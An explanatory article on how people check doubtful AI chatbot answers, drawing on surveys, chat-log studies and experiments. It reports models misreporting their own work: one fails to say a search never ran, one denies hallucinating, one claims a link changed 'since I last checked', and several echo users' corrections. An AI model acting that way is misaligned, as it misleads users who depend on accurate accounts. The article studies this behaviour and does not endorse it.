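# How people check doubtful answers from AI models

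## Why AI answers leave users in doubt

People who ask AI models questions often have to judge for themselves whether the answers are right. They ask the model for a source, ask it to check its own answer, put the same question to a second model, or look the matter up elsewhere. A language model is trained on large amounts of text and answers by generating text piece by piece. A chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a language model with a conversational interface. These models make far fewer factual errors than they did in 2023, but they still make some, and it is hard to tell from the wording of an answer where the errors are.

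In an invented but ordinary case, a tenant asks a chatbot how many days a landlord has to return a deposit, and the answer is 60. The tenant remembers reading 30 in a city leaflet and types that in. The next reply opens with an apology, changes the figure to 30 and explains why 30 is correct. Now unsure of both numbers, the tenant asks where the rule comes from. The reply cites a numbered section of a housing statute and summarises it in two sentences.

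The tenant cannot tell from the screen how reliable that reply is. The statute may set the limit at 30 days or deal with something else, and the cited section may not exist at all, since models sometimes invent references. The model may also have taken the figure of 30 from the tenant's own message rather than from anything it learned about housing law. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026), a paper on legal tests for AI and on people who go to court without a lawyer, treats this last kind of case, in which the model builds its answer on the user's mistaken legal premise, as the most worrying outcome and probably the most likely.

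### How a model produces an answer

A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it processes the conversation so far, including the part of the answer it has already generated, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, usually from among the most probable, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. The probabilities come from training. Developers first feed the model a huge body of text and adjust its internal numbers so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. Later phases reward answers that people or automatic graders judge to be good. Many current models also generate long reasoning before the answer, which helps with some mistakes, though they generate the reasoning token by token too.

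This basic procedure doesn't check whether a sentence is true. The same computation produces a wrong "60 days" and a correct "30 days", and both fit the grammar and tone of a legal explanation. Models learn grammar and tone most thoroughly because every page of the training text is an example of them, while one city's deposit rule may appear on a few pages or none. So the prose is about equally smooth whether or not the facts are right. Readers are used to people, who often hesitate or use vague phrases when they don't know something. Researchers use the word hallucination for a false or invented statement that a model presents as fact.

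A model can generate "I don't know" but often doesn't, partly because of how developers score it. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, argued in September 2025 that tests which count only correct answers reward guessing, according to the summary in brainai-pro.pages.dev's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025). Suppose a model has a 20% chance of guessing a date correctly. If a right answer earns 1 point and everything else earns 0, a guess earns 0.2 points on average and "I don't know" earns 0. If a wrong answer loses a point and "I don't know" still earns 0, the same guess averages 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 points, and guessing scores better only when the model is more likely to be right than wrong. Developers who tune their models to the first kind of score will tend to get models that guess.

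Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, compared its Mythos 5.1 with the earlier Mythos 5 on factual questions without search. Mythos 5.1 declined fewer questions and gave more correct answers, but it also gave more incorrect ones, and its net score was slightly lower.

### What a search tool changes

Many chatbots now have a search tool that lets the model fetch web pages or documents. The model generates a query, a separate program runs it and adds text from the results to the conversation, and the model then uses that text to generate its answer. Search helps most with recent facts and rare ones, which training covers badly. It also gives users a link to open.

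Even when a model searches the web, its answer is still generated text and can go wrong at each stage. The query may miss the right page, the page may be out of date or about another city, and the summary may not match the page. Users also cannot always tell from the answer whether the model searched at all. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September 2026, describes a test of this. Testers set a task that would normally require a search while the search tool was unavailable, and counted how often the model's final message failed to acknowledge the problem. With both models at maximum reasoning effort, the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed about ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. This means that users of the older model sometimes got an answer with no warning that the search had never run.

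### How this differs from a web search

If the tenant had used a search engine, the results might have listed the city's housing office, a law firm's blog and a tenants' forum. The search engine chooses and ranks these pages, sometimes badly, but other people wrote them. The tenant can see who wrote each page and read the rule in their words. If the housing office and the law firm both give 30 days, their agreement is some evidence that the figure is right, because they could have disagreed.

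In the conversation with the chatbot, one system makes the claim, names the authority for it and describes what the authority contains. These three things will usually agree whether or not the claim is true, because the model generates each of them with the earlier ones in view. (The contrast is less sharp than it was, since search engines now often put an AI-written summary above their results.)

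How far a confirming reply should move the tenant depends on how often the same reply would appear if the answer were wrong. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the tenant thinks the 30-day answer is 80% likely to be right. Suppose also that the model, when asked for a source, names a plausible statute in 95 of 100 cases where its answer is right and in 80 of 100 cases where it is wrong. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, the tenant's confidence should rise to

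0.8 × 0.95 / (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.80) ≈ 0.83,

which is hardly a change. Now suppose that the tenant opens the statute on the government's own site, and that this would turn up a 30-day rule in 95 of 100 cases where the answer is right but in only 2 of 100 where it is wrong. Starting again from 80%, confidence rises to more than 99%. The same arithmetic applies to any way of checking an answer. A check is informative to the extent that right and wrong answers fare differently under it, and a reply that looks the same in both cases tells the user next to nothing, however detailed it is.

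### Trust, reliance and verification

People use "trusting AI" to mean several things that researchers need to distinguish, including trust, which is an attitude, and reliance, which is a behaviour. Trust is the expectation that the model will help under uncertainty. A tenant who expects the chatbot to be good at housing questions trusts it, even before asking one. Reliance is acting on the answer, as the tenant does by writing to the landlord on day 31 to demand the money. People can do either without the other. For example, someone with a deadline in ten minutes may act on an answer they only half believe.

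Verification is anything a user does, inside or outside the conversation, to find out whether an answer is right. Asking the chatbot for the section number and phoning the housing office both count, although a user can learn very different things from each.

Users can rely on AI answers too much or too little. Overreliance means accepting a wrong answer, as the tenant would by waiting 60 days when the law allows 30. Underreliance means rejecting a right one, for instance by dismissing a correct answer of 30 days and paying a lawyer for the same figure. A low rate of one error doesn't show good judgment on its own, because a user can avoid underreliance by believing every answer or overreliance by believing none. Researchers call a person's trust calibrated when it rises and falls with how reliable the model is on the question at hand.

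### How many users worry about errors

In a poll by KFF, a US health policy organisation, 29% of Americans said they used AI tools or chatbots at least monthly for health information and advice, up from 17% in 2024 (ABC News, *Americans are increasingly using AI bots*, 2026). Of these users, 56% were confident that they could tell true from false in the chatbots' answers, but a large minority were not.

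The largest body of evidence on what users fear comes from Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*. During one week in December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to a written interview conducted by a version of Claude, and 80,508 people took part, across 159 countries and 70 languages. Claude asked them, among other things, whether AI could develop in ways contrary to what they valued, then sorted their free-form answers into categories, assigning each person as many as applied. The most common concern was unreliability, at 26.7%, which included hallucinations, inaccuracy, fake citations and the burden of checking. Respondents raised it on their own, since the question did not mention errors. Jobs and the economy followed at 22.3%, and the loss of human autonomy at 21.9%.

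A second count in the same study covered remarks made anywhere in each interview about how AI affects decisions. 37% described unreliability as a harm, while 22% described better decisions as a benefit. Of the five pairs of harms and benefits in the study, this was the only one in which the harm came up more often. Of those who raised the harm, 79% had experienced it directly. People in law, finance, government and healthcare mentioned AI's effect on decisions at nearly twice the average rate. Nearly half of the lawyers had encountered unreliability themselves, yet lawyers also reported the highest rate of actual benefit to their decisions, so bad experiences had evidently not stopped them from using AI.

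In the interviews, one researcher described answers that were "internally consistent, confident, and wrong in subtle but compounding ways". A respondent in the United States complained of a permanent "fact-check tax", saying that when an assistant sounds sure but is often wrong, the user has to treat everything it produces as suspect.

These percentages describe active Claude users who chose to take part, so the 27% is not the share of all people who worry about unreliability. Anthropic notes that these users had already found enough value in AI to keep using it. The sample leaves out people who have never used a chatbot, people who tried one and gave up, and people who use only competing products (although respondents talked about AI in general). The absence of people who gave up probably matters most here, because some of them will have quit over wrong answers, and leaving them out would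 make the figure for unreliability too low. On the other hand, regular users have more chances to run into errors than the general public, which could make it too high.

### How often current models are wrong

Some alarming error rates that are still cited come from old models. In 2024, Dahl and colleagues tested chatbots on questions about US federal court cases and found hallucination rates from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* cites those figures and says that models have become much better since, but that hallucinations still appeared in court filings by prominent law firms in April 2026.

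Error rates are far lower on everyday questions. The news site Aigazine reported OpenAI's results for GPT-5.2 Thinking, a December 2025 model, on thousands of prompts that resemble real ChatGPT conversations. About 0.8% of individual claims were wrong, and 5.8% of responses, or roughly one in seventeen, contained at least one major error. The second rate is much higher because a response contains many claims, and a major error in any of them is enough for the response to count. It is also the more useful rate for users.

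OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on conversations in which users of its earlier models had flagged a factual error. The company found that GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was much less likely to repeat the flagged mistake. OpenAI warns that these conversations are unusually prone to hallucination, so the test shows progress between models but not how often they make errors in everyday use.

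Even the best models fail to answer many hard questions correctly. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 benchmark from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, tests how well models recall facts in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. The firm had removed the questions that had become too easy. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest "hallucination rate", at 4%. This rate is the number of wrong answers divided by all the responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals, so it does not mean that 4% of all the model's answers were wrong.

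The benchmark also has a net score, which rewards correct answers and penalises wrong ones but not refusals. Its range of −100 to 100 suggests that it is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. On that assumption, Claude Fable 5.1, with 68% right and a net score of 46, gave wrong answers to about 22% of the questions. Gemini 4 Carbon had the top net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%, which works out at about 59% right and 5% wrong. The rest were refusals and partial answers. Excluding those, about one in four answers from Claude Fable 5.1 was wrong, against about one in fourteen from Gemini 4 Carbon. Claude Fable 5.1 got more questions right, but its answers to hard questions were riskier to believe, at least without a search tool.

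Users seldom know which kind of question they have asked. The tenant's question looks like an everyday one, but training text usually contains little about a single city's rules, so the risk of error may be closer to the benchmark's figures than to the rate for ordinary conversation.

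## How users check answers, and how often

The tenant in the deposit example questioned the chatbot twice, once by citing the leaflet's 30 days to dispute the answer and once by asking where the rule came from. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, distinguish checking requests from challenges. In a checking request, the user asks for evidence, the grounds for a claim or confirmation, as in "What is your source?" or "Are you sure?". In a challenge, the user disputes the answer or proposes a correction, as in "The city leaflet says 30 days". A message that does both counts as a challenge.

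The difference affects what a user can learn from the next reply. After a challenge, the model may just repeat the user's figure, as it may have done with the tenant's 30 days. A checking request gives the model no figure to copy, although "Are you sure?" still signals doubt.

### The main ways of checking

Users can also deal with doubt outside the conversation. This table lists the usual methods, with the tenant's question as the example.

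| Method | What the tenant might do | Visible in the conversation? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ask for a source | Type "Which law says that?" | Yes |
| Ask for reasons or confirmation | Type "Are you sure it's 60 days?" | Yes |
| Dispute the answer | Type "The leaflet says 30" | Yes |
| Search elsewhere | Open the city's housing page | No |
| Consult another model | Put the question to a second chatbot | No |
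| Postpone judgment | Remember the doubt and settle it before writing to the landlord | No |
| Drop the doubtful part | Leave the deadline out of the letter | Rarely |

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, sorted dissatisfied users' messages into four kinds: rephrasing the request, pointing out an error, pointing out an error and correcting it, and asking for missing information. A user who rephrases a request may doubt the answer or may only want a longer one.

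### Checks and challenges in chat logs

The largest count of how often users check answers comes from saved conversations, which Biswas and Lin took from two collections. ShareChat consists of conversations that users shared publicly, here from ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity between April 2023 and October 2025. WildChat consists of ChatGPT conversations whose users agreed to their release. Biswas and Lin paired each answer with the user's next message, which gave 489,283 labelled pairs from 98,007 English conversations.

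A language model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, then labelled every reply. It received the answer, the reply, some of the earlier conversation and written rules for four labels. "Checking" and "challenging" had the meanings given above. "Accepting" meant the user carried on without a visible check or challenge, whether or not they expressed agreement. The fourth label, "not qualifying", covered cases where the answer contained nothing to check or the reply did not engage with the answer.

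About three quarters of the pairs (368,644) qualified. Users checked or challenged the answer in 28.7% of these: 30.3% in ShareChat and 25.2% in WildChat.

That rate covers only the answers that users replied to. If each conversation ended with an answer from the chatbot, as most do, the count left out about one answer in six. It also left out every conversation that consisted of a single question and answer. Some users who didn't reply will have been satisfied and others will have left to look the matter up, so it is hard to say whether the omission raises or lowers the rate.

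Biswas and Lin also looked at what users could check in the qualifying answers. They found language that invokes an outside authority, such as "research suggests" or a mention of experts, in 31.9% of the answers, and a written web address in only 1.33%. The two were almost uncorrelated, so answers with such language were hardly more likely than others to include a web address.

Both figures need adjusting. A reviewer checked about 20 of the answers flagged for authority language and found it in only two thirds of them, which would lower the 31.9% to about 21%. The figure for links is probably too low, because the released records omit some of what users saw on screen. For example, only 0.5% of the recorded answers from Perplexity, a search service that normally cites web pages, had written links. The records also begin before search tools were common in chatbots. Even so, the wide gap between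 the two figures means that many users read answers that sounded sourced and had to ask for the source or find one themselves.

### Where the checking happens

Checks and challenges cluster in some conversations, so the average of 28.7% does not mean that a typical user questions every third or fourth answer. Biswas and Lin ranked the 18,847 conversations with at least five qualifying replies by how often the user checked or challenged. In the top tenth, users did so in more than 70% of their replies. The top tenth included 14.0% of the conversations that opened with a request for technical help, 12.4% of those that opened with a search for information, and 5.2% of those about writing.

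The wording of the answer only weakly predicted how the user reacted. Users checked or challenged hedged answers slightly more often than unhedged ones, and refusals considerably more often. But a statistical model that used only features of the answer like these scored 0.551 at predicting the user's next reply, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A model that used the topic, the type of request and the position in the conversation scored 0.592, which is still poor.

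In WildChat, users checked or challenged 34.8% of the qualifying answers from a late version of GPT-4o and 20.1% of those from one version of GPT-3.5, a less capable model. The two models had different users and tasks, so this doesn't show that better answers provoke more doubt, but it does mean that a high rate of checking is poor evidence of a bad model.

One possible reason for the clustering is that a user who catches one error starts looking for others. At first sight, the data seem to support this. Users were 25.5 percentage points more likely to check or challenge a qualifying answer if they had checked or challenged the previous one. The next table gives the probabilities for consecutive replies.

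| Previous reply | Next: accepting | Next: checking | Next: challenging | Next: not qualifying |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accepting | 64.8% | 8.2% | 10.1% | 16.9% |
| Checking | 43.8% | 21.9% | 17.4% | 16.9% |
| Challenging | 39.9% | 10.4% | 34.6% | 15.0% |

The same pattern would also appear if some conversations had a lot of scrutiny throughout and others had almost none. To separate the two explanations, Biswas and Lin tested whether users were more sceptical right after a sceptical reply than at other points in the same conversation. Across all conversations, the 25.5-point gap fell to −2.9 points, but this method gives estimates that are too low when conversations are short. In conversations with at least ten qualifying replies, the effect was +3.9 points. A correction for short conversations gave an estimate of +7.6 points, though the correction is rather unstable.

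They also shuffled the order of the replies within each conversation. In the real data, a challenge followed another challenge 24.6 points more often than it followed an accepting reply. After shuffling, the difference was 18.3 points, so the order accounted for only about 6 points. For checking requests, it accounted for about 3 points.

Most of the repetition therefore comes from differences between conversations. A sceptical user, a difficult task or a run of bad answers could each cause such a difference, and the analysis does not distinguish between these causes.

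### How reliable the automated labels are

One person reviewed 650 of the 489,283 pairs without seeing the model's labels, and agreed with 92% of the "challenging" labels, 89% of the "checking" labels and 81% of the "accepting" labels. No second person labelled the same messages, so it is unknown how well two people would agree on whether a message is checking or challenging.

The review also did not measure how many checks and challenges the model missed. Given the 81%, it seems to have missed some. If that rate held throughout, about 14% of all qualifying pairs would be wrongly labelled "accepting", while at most 3% would be wrongly labelled as checks or challenges. The overall figure of 28.7% is therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

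Liu and colleagues had the same problem with a simpler task. They read 109 conversations and marked every message in which the user gave feedback on the previous answer, whether praise, complaint or correction. GPT-4o-mini, given written instructions and examples, found only 36% of these messages. GPT-4o-mini is a small and now old model, and feedback is a broader category than scrutiny, so the figure can't be applied to Biswas and Lin's labels. The researchers agreed well with each other on whether a message was feedback, but less well on which kind.

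### Checking in conversations with Claude

Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) examined 9,830 Claude.ai conversations from one week in January 2026, each with several exchanges, for 11 behaviours that the researchers regard as signs of skilful use. A version of Claude decided whether each behaviour was present in each conversation, rather than in each reply. Three of these behaviours concern doubt. Users checked important facts or claims in 8.7% of conversations, questioned Claude's reasoning in 15.8% and noticed that Claude might be missing context in 20.3%.

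These rates look low beside the 28.7% from the chat logs, particularly since a conversation contains several replies that a user could check. The most likely reason is that the definitions differ. Biswas and Lin count every "Are you sure?" and every specific correction, while Anthropic's fact-checking category is much narrower. Survey figures are higher still. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38% of participants said they always verify what a model tells them, and in *Verification Without Distrust* (2026), 68% said they always verify factual content.

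In 1,209 of the conversations, Claude produced what Anthropic calls an artifact, such as a document, a program or an interactive tool. All three behaviours were less common in those conversations.

| Behaviour | With an artifact | Without an artifact |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Checks facts | 5.5% | 9.2% |
| Questions reasoning | 13% | 16.2% |
| Notices missing context | 15.8% | 21% |

The samples are large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation. The gap in fact-checking is also large in relative terms, at about 40%.

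Users were in some ways more involved when they asked for a document or program. They explained their goals more often than other users did, and they refined the result in 94.1% of these conversations, compared with 84.5% of the rest. In the whole sample, users questioned Claude's reasoning in 17.9% of the conversations in which they refined the work and in 3.2% of the others. Since users refined documents and programs more often, one would have expected them to question Claude's reasoning more often in these conversations too.

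Anthropic offers three possible explanations. Users may assume that polished work is finished. Accuracy may matter less in some of these tasks, such as designing the look of an app. Or users may test the work where Anthropic cannot observe it, by running the code, trying out the app or showing a draft to a colleague.

The last explanation is quite plausible for programs. Running a program is often a better check than asking Claude whether it works, because a broken program will often crash or give a visibly wrong result. The explanation is less convincing for documents, because a wrong figure in a report looks no different from a right one. Separate rates for code and documents would help test the explanation, but Anthropic did not publish them.

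### What chat logs leave out

Biswas and Lin's data also lack outside checks. If the tenant opens the statute on the government's site, finds the 30-day rule and returns to ask for help with a letter, the log contains only the request for a letter, which is correctly labelled "accepting".

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, used a browser extension to record this hidden part. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each with a chatbot's answer already on the screen. Three of the answers were wrong. Participants could message the chatbot, press a button for a web search or use any other site, and the extension recorded which pages they opened.

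Of the participants, 82 visited at least one website that was not an AI tool for every one of the six questions, 63 did so for none, and 54 did so for some. Visiting such sites was more common than asking the chatbot anything further. Participants almost always found these pages themselves, as only 1% of the visits were to links the chatbot had supplied.

The experiment probably encouraged checking, because every answer had a search button beside it, participants earned a small bonus for accuracy, and they knew that the extension was recording them. The 41% who looked up every question are unlikely to do the same at home. The split between people who always checked and people who never did is more informative than that figure. It resembles the clustering in the chat logs, but differences in task cannot explain it here, because everyone had the same six questions. When Yazan and colleagues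 modelled who visited outside sites, they found very large differences between participants and almost none between questions.

Logs also seldom record whether a user opened a source. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to use nine AI systems and judge the accuracy of the answers. Even with that instruction, the students rarely looked at the references. The rates were highest in ChatGPT, at about 22% for hovering over a reference and about 12% for clicking on one. These figures are rough because the sample was small and the systems date from July 2025, but they suggest that users don't open most of the links an answer provides.

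Users' beliefs about an answer leave even less trace. A user who moves on to the next question may have believed the answer, known from experience that it was right, or spotted a mistake and decided that it didn't matter. Researchers have to ask users which it was.

### How users choose a method

In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 12 people to think aloud while they read. The participants were mostly in their early twenties and used language models every day. Each read three long texts by a small model, Qwen3-8B: a biography, an account of a historical event and an explanation of a scientific concept. The researchers chose topics that people would recognise but not know in detail. Participants highlighted whatever seemed doubtful, explained why, and described what they would do about it. The researchers then interviewed them.

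Participants mostly used a web search to check a single fact, such as a name, date or place. One explained that "searching would be faster". They found exact details suspicious and easy to check.

When a passage was vague or used an unfamiliar term, participants preferred to ask the same model to explain it or fill in the background. A vague passage is hard to turn into a search query, and one participant felt that the model "had the grounding" to answer directly. Asking the model is a sensible way to find out what a passage means. The explanation is much less useful for judging whether the passage is true, because the same model wrote both, but it may make a vague statement specific enough to look up.

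Participants rarely checked a long doubtful passage claim by claim. They said they would have the model rewrite or summarise it, compare it with another model's version, or give up on it. If a doubt seemed unimportant, or settling it seemed like a lot of work, they put off checking it. One participant would "keep it in mind as uncertain" and read on.

The choice depended on how much text was in doubt, what had raised the doubt and how much effort a check would take. The dozen young people mostly described what they intended to do with texts they had no personal need to rely on, and people with a deadline may well do less checking.

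In a later experiment by Mei and colleagues, 18 people actually checked statements written by AI. Each had to prepare two AI-written texts for a teammate and could check only five statements in each. They could open a Wikipedia page, ask the model that had written the text, ask a different model, leave the check for later or rely on their own knowledge. Wikipedia was the most common choice. One participant avoided the original model because it might "force an explanation that it is correct". Another said that hearing the same thing twice from a model would not settle the question.

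For one of the two texts, participants had only a label on each sentence that rated its support as low, medium or high. A Wikipedia check then took about four minutes on average, including the time to record a verdict. At that pace a dozen facts would take most of an hour, which helps to explain why the readers in the interviews were so selective. On average, participants spent 1.75 of their five checks on statements that contained no error. For the other text they used U-Lens, a tool that ranks the doubtful statements and explains what might be wrong with each. That average then fell to 0.13, and a Wikipedia check took about three minutes. However, several participants noticed that they read the unmarked sentences less carefully, and one said they would never have checked an error in a sentence that U-Lens had not marked.

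## What makes users doubt an answer, and how checking becomes a habit

The tenant doubted the 60-day answer because a city leaflet had given 30 days. Someone who had never read the leaflet would have had no particular reason to question the 60-day answer. Users notice errors mostly by comparing answers with what they already know, so people who know least about a subject are the least likely to realise they should check.

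### What prompts doubt

*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* reports a survey of 192 people about their everyday use of ChatGPT. Researchers at a German university recruited them through the university, LinkedIn and email, and ran the survey online from December 2024 to January 2025. Almost all the participants lived in Germany or Switzerland, and about four in five used language models at least weekly. They answered up to 4 multiple-choice and 11 open questions. One researcher sorted the free-text answers into categories, and another checked the sorting.

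All but five respondents had used a language model, and 68% of these users said they had come across a hallucination. Of those who had, 58% recognised it by the poor quality of the content, such as an inconsistent or plainly wrong answer, and 5% mentioned intuition or common sense. Another 14% of users could not say whether they had ever come across one. "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected," one wrote. The 18% who said they had not come across one may also have been affected without noticing, since people don't recognise a hallucination they believe.

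The role of prior knowledge is clearest among people who cannot look at what they are asking about. In *Say It My Way*, Zamiri Zeraati, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied 11 blind people who used Be My AI, a phone app feature that describes photos and answers questions about them. After a lab session, participants used it in daily life for ten days, shared 363 conversations and discussed some of them in an interview. One asked for the expiry date on a bag of salad and got "February 2024", but she knew the salad couldn't be that old. Another got a price of $699.90 for a dog bed in a supermarket and asked whether the label said $69.99.

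Both users could doubt the answer without seeing the label because they knew roughly what the label should say. By contrast, a few participants accepted wrong readings of microwave control panels and washing machine knobs, which were difficult to check and gave them less to compare the answer with.

Other signs of error take less knowledge to notice. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, asked people what had made them check AI answers to medical questions. Some remembered wrong answers from earlier use of AI. Others mentioned broken or irrelevant links, reasoning that contradicted itself, or the complexity of the question. Anyone who looks can notice a broken link or a contradiction, but many wrong answers contain neither. The tenant's first answer was a single number with no link, so it could not have contained either one.

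### Checking without a sign of error

Users may also check an answer because of their situation, even if nothing about the answer seems odd. In the German survey, 38% said they always verified ChatGPT's answers, 51% said they did so selectively and 11% said they never did. A quarter said their checking depended on how serious the consequences of a mistake would be. They checked material for university essays or work, but not simple facts or general knowledge.

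One participant was more likely to check an answer when a mistake would have a greater impact, when they were less able to judge the answer from their own knowledge, and when it seemed more illogical. Only the last of these depends on noticing something wrong. A tenant who knows nothing about housing law still knows that their deposit matters and that the subject is unfamiliar, which is reason enough to look up the rule.

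People who don't check answers may not see their own lack of knowledge as a reason to check. Only 3% of participants, or about six people, explained why they did not verify answers. One "thought ChatGPT was reputable", and another assumed it took its information from valid Google sources. The researchers attribute most failures to check to a lack of knowledge, which is plausible but based on very few comments.

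Several participants relied on intuition. One checked answers that seemed "wrong or unclear", and another followed instinct when an answer seemed strange. The researchers recommend intuition as a quick filter when checking isn't practical, but warn that it can create unwarranted confidence. Intuition about a subject comes largely from experience with it, so it is probably least reliable on the subjects where users most need help.

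The 38% figure is also probably too high. Some participants who said they always verified answers also admitted to relying uncritically on summaries. The researchers cite a 2025 survey by the consulting firm EY in which only 27% of users in Germany verified AI-generated content.

### Showing users where the model is uncertain

A warning attached to the answer might help users who know too little to spot an error. Villavicencio and colleagues tested three kinds of warning in an online experiment. They recruited 275 people in the United States and excluded 83 who failed screening or attention checks. This left 192 people, with 48 in each of four groups. Nearly all had a university degree, and none worked in medicine.

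Each participant answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions with the help of a prepared answer from GPT-4o mini. Four of the prepared answers were right and four were wrong. Participants could open links in the answer or use a search panel beside it. The text of the answers was the same for everyone, but the groups saw different information about uncertainty:

- The first group saw none.
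- The second saw a bar with one percentage for the whole answer, which the researchers obtained by asking the model how uncertain it was.
- The third saw a diagram that divided the answer into a main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own percentage.
- The fourth saw the answer with its less probable words shaded red. If the model had given a word a probability of 0.7 when generating it, the display showed an uncertainty of 30%.

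The shading measures how probable each word was, which is different from whether the statement is true. A word can be improbable just because several other words would have fitted equally well.

| Uncertainty display | Agreed with the AI | Agreed when it was wrong | Confidence in own answer (1–5) | Correct final answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 67.4% | 51.7% | 4.25 | 65.7% |
| One score | 65.7% | 55.1% | 4.09 | 61.7% |
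| Diagram | 66.9% | 51.9% | 3.96 | 64.6% |
| Shaded words | 73.0% | 57.3% | 4.16 | 64.8% |

None of the displays made participants significantly more accurate. Shading the words made them agree with the AI more often, though a warning should have the opposite effect when half the answers are wrong. The single score and the diagram made participants less confident in their own answers but did not change how often they agreed with the AI.

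The diagram also reduced checking. Participants who saw it opened a link for 31.8% of the questions, compared with 55.7% in the group without a display, and searched the web for 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. The other two displays had no significant effect on either behavior. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people treated the diagram itself as a check and so felt less need to look elsewhere.

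The diagram may mainly have saved people searches they didn't need. Participants who saw it ran searches on 33.9% of the questions the AI had got wrong, but on only 15.7% of those it had got right. The group without a display searched on close to 34% of questions overall, and did not search significantly more for wrong answers than for right ones. But participants with the diagram still accepted about half of the wrong answers, so any better targeting of their searches did not help them much.

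Some participants took the displays as a prompt to check. One wrote that at around 50% uncertainty "I had to really dig". Others complained that the stated certainty did not match the quality of the answers. Models often overstate their confidence, and the researchers did not correct for this in the single scores or the word shading. A display with more accurate estimates might work better. The questions were also hard to settle with a search, and one participant who reported checking carefully and feeling very confident got half the answers wrong.

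Many people in the group without a display also checked the answers, because they already knew that AI makes mistakes. Some knew this from errors they had encountered.

### What users do after an obvious error

In the master's thesis *I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister*, written at Radboud University, Erdal (2025) studied what happens just after a user notices an error. Erdal searched WildChat, the collection of ChatGPT conversations described earlier, for cases in which a user disputed an answer and was still dissatisfied after the next reply. Erdal found 24 such conversations and analysed six in detail. They date from 2023 and 2024 and involve GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so current models may behave differently.

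Users often began by correcting the model. One pointed out that the asteroid Perdix has the number 8758, not 11195. The model apologised and accepted the new number, but did not explain the mistake. When the user asked "did you hallucinate?", the model denied it and attributed the mistake to "an error in the information provided".

Another user wanted a paragraph on *Nancy B. v. Hôtel-Dieu de Québec*, a Canadian case about a patient's right to refuse treatment, and had to correct the model three times. After each of the first two corrections, the model apologized, wrote "You are correct" and gave another false account of the case. In one of these, it described the patient as in a coma and unable to decide, although the user had just written that she made the decision herself. The third time, the user pasted in 175 words of correct information, and the model paraphrased it.

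Some users tested the model with questions they could already answer. A user looking for ancient Greek texts about Olympic victors received a quotation from the travel writer Pausanias with a link to the passage. The link worked, but the quotation wasn't on the page. When the user pointed this out, the model gave a longer version of the same quotation. The user then asked for the full text of the section, which was on the page they had already opened. The model invented another version, and the user left without comment. Another user, who was sure of a song's title, was more patient and rejected two wrong titles before typing the right one in capitals.

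In the fifth case, a user asked for a laptop's support page and received three broken links in a row. The user's complaint gave the thesis its title. The model replied that the link might have changed "since I last checked", although it had never checked it. Erdal calls this "performative accountability", because the reply looks like an explanation but the model has no memory of why it generated the earlier text. Such replies may also mislead users, since someone who believes the link has changed has no reason to conclude that the model invents links.

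Of these five users, only the one reading Pausanias gave up on the conversation right after the failed test. The asteroid user asked for a new overview and included the correct number in the request. The user with the court case thanked the model for a usable paragraph, came back eleven hours later and had it write parts of an essay. The laptop user moved on to other topics, and the conversation about the hymn continued too.

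### Do errors drive users away?

An older account, algorithm aversion, would predict that more of these users would leave. This is the tendency to abandon an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when it is more accurate than the alternative. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey introduced the term in 2015. In their experiments, people who had watched a statistical model make forecasts were less willing to choose it over a human forecaster than people who had not, even if they had seen it outperform the human.

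The German survey fits this account only in part. When asked how hallucinations had affected their trust, 49% of participants reported no change, 20% a slight loss and 31% a large loss. Some of the large losses happened during the survey, which showed participants an example of a hallucination. After seeing it, one participant wrote that "now every answer AI has ever given me makes me feel insecure". Yet few people described using ChatGPT less. One had gone back to searching with Google. Another had become "a bit suspicious" but used ChatGPT as much as before.

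One likely reason for the difference is that chatbot users have more options than the people in the forecasting experiments, who had to choose between the model and a human. A chatbot user can keep the chatbot and check some of its answers, or stop using it for one kind of task. Several of the blind participants, for example, trusted Be My AI to identify food or clothing but turned to a sighted person for medication, where a mistake could be dangerous.

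However, these samples are poorly suited to finding people who quit. The survey reached mostly current users, and mistrust was among the reasons its five non-users gave for staying away. Erdal selected conversations in which the user disputed at least two answers, which excludes anyone who quit after the first error. The studies show that many people keep using a model that has misled them, but they can't show what share quit.

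### How one error becomes a rule

An error can change how a user treats later answers only if the user notices it and generalizes from it. Someone who finds an invented reference might decide that this one answer was bad, that the model is weak on this subject, or that it invents references in general. The last conclusion can lead to a rule such as "always ask for references", much as some researchers came to distrust all of a model's references after finding invented ones.

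A standing rule to check every answer of a certain kind has an important advantage over waiting for something to look wrong, because it also covers subjects the user knows nothing about. Whether the rule catches errors then depends on how good the check is.

The studies show parts of this process, but none follows a user through all of it. Erdal suggests that the false quotation from Pausanias undermined the user's trust in a list of ten texts the model had supplied earlier. If so, the user generalised from one error, but never said so. In the larger chat logs, one sceptical reply made another only slightly more likely once the analysis allowed for differences between conversations. Users therefore probably don't often form a lasting rule within a single conversation.

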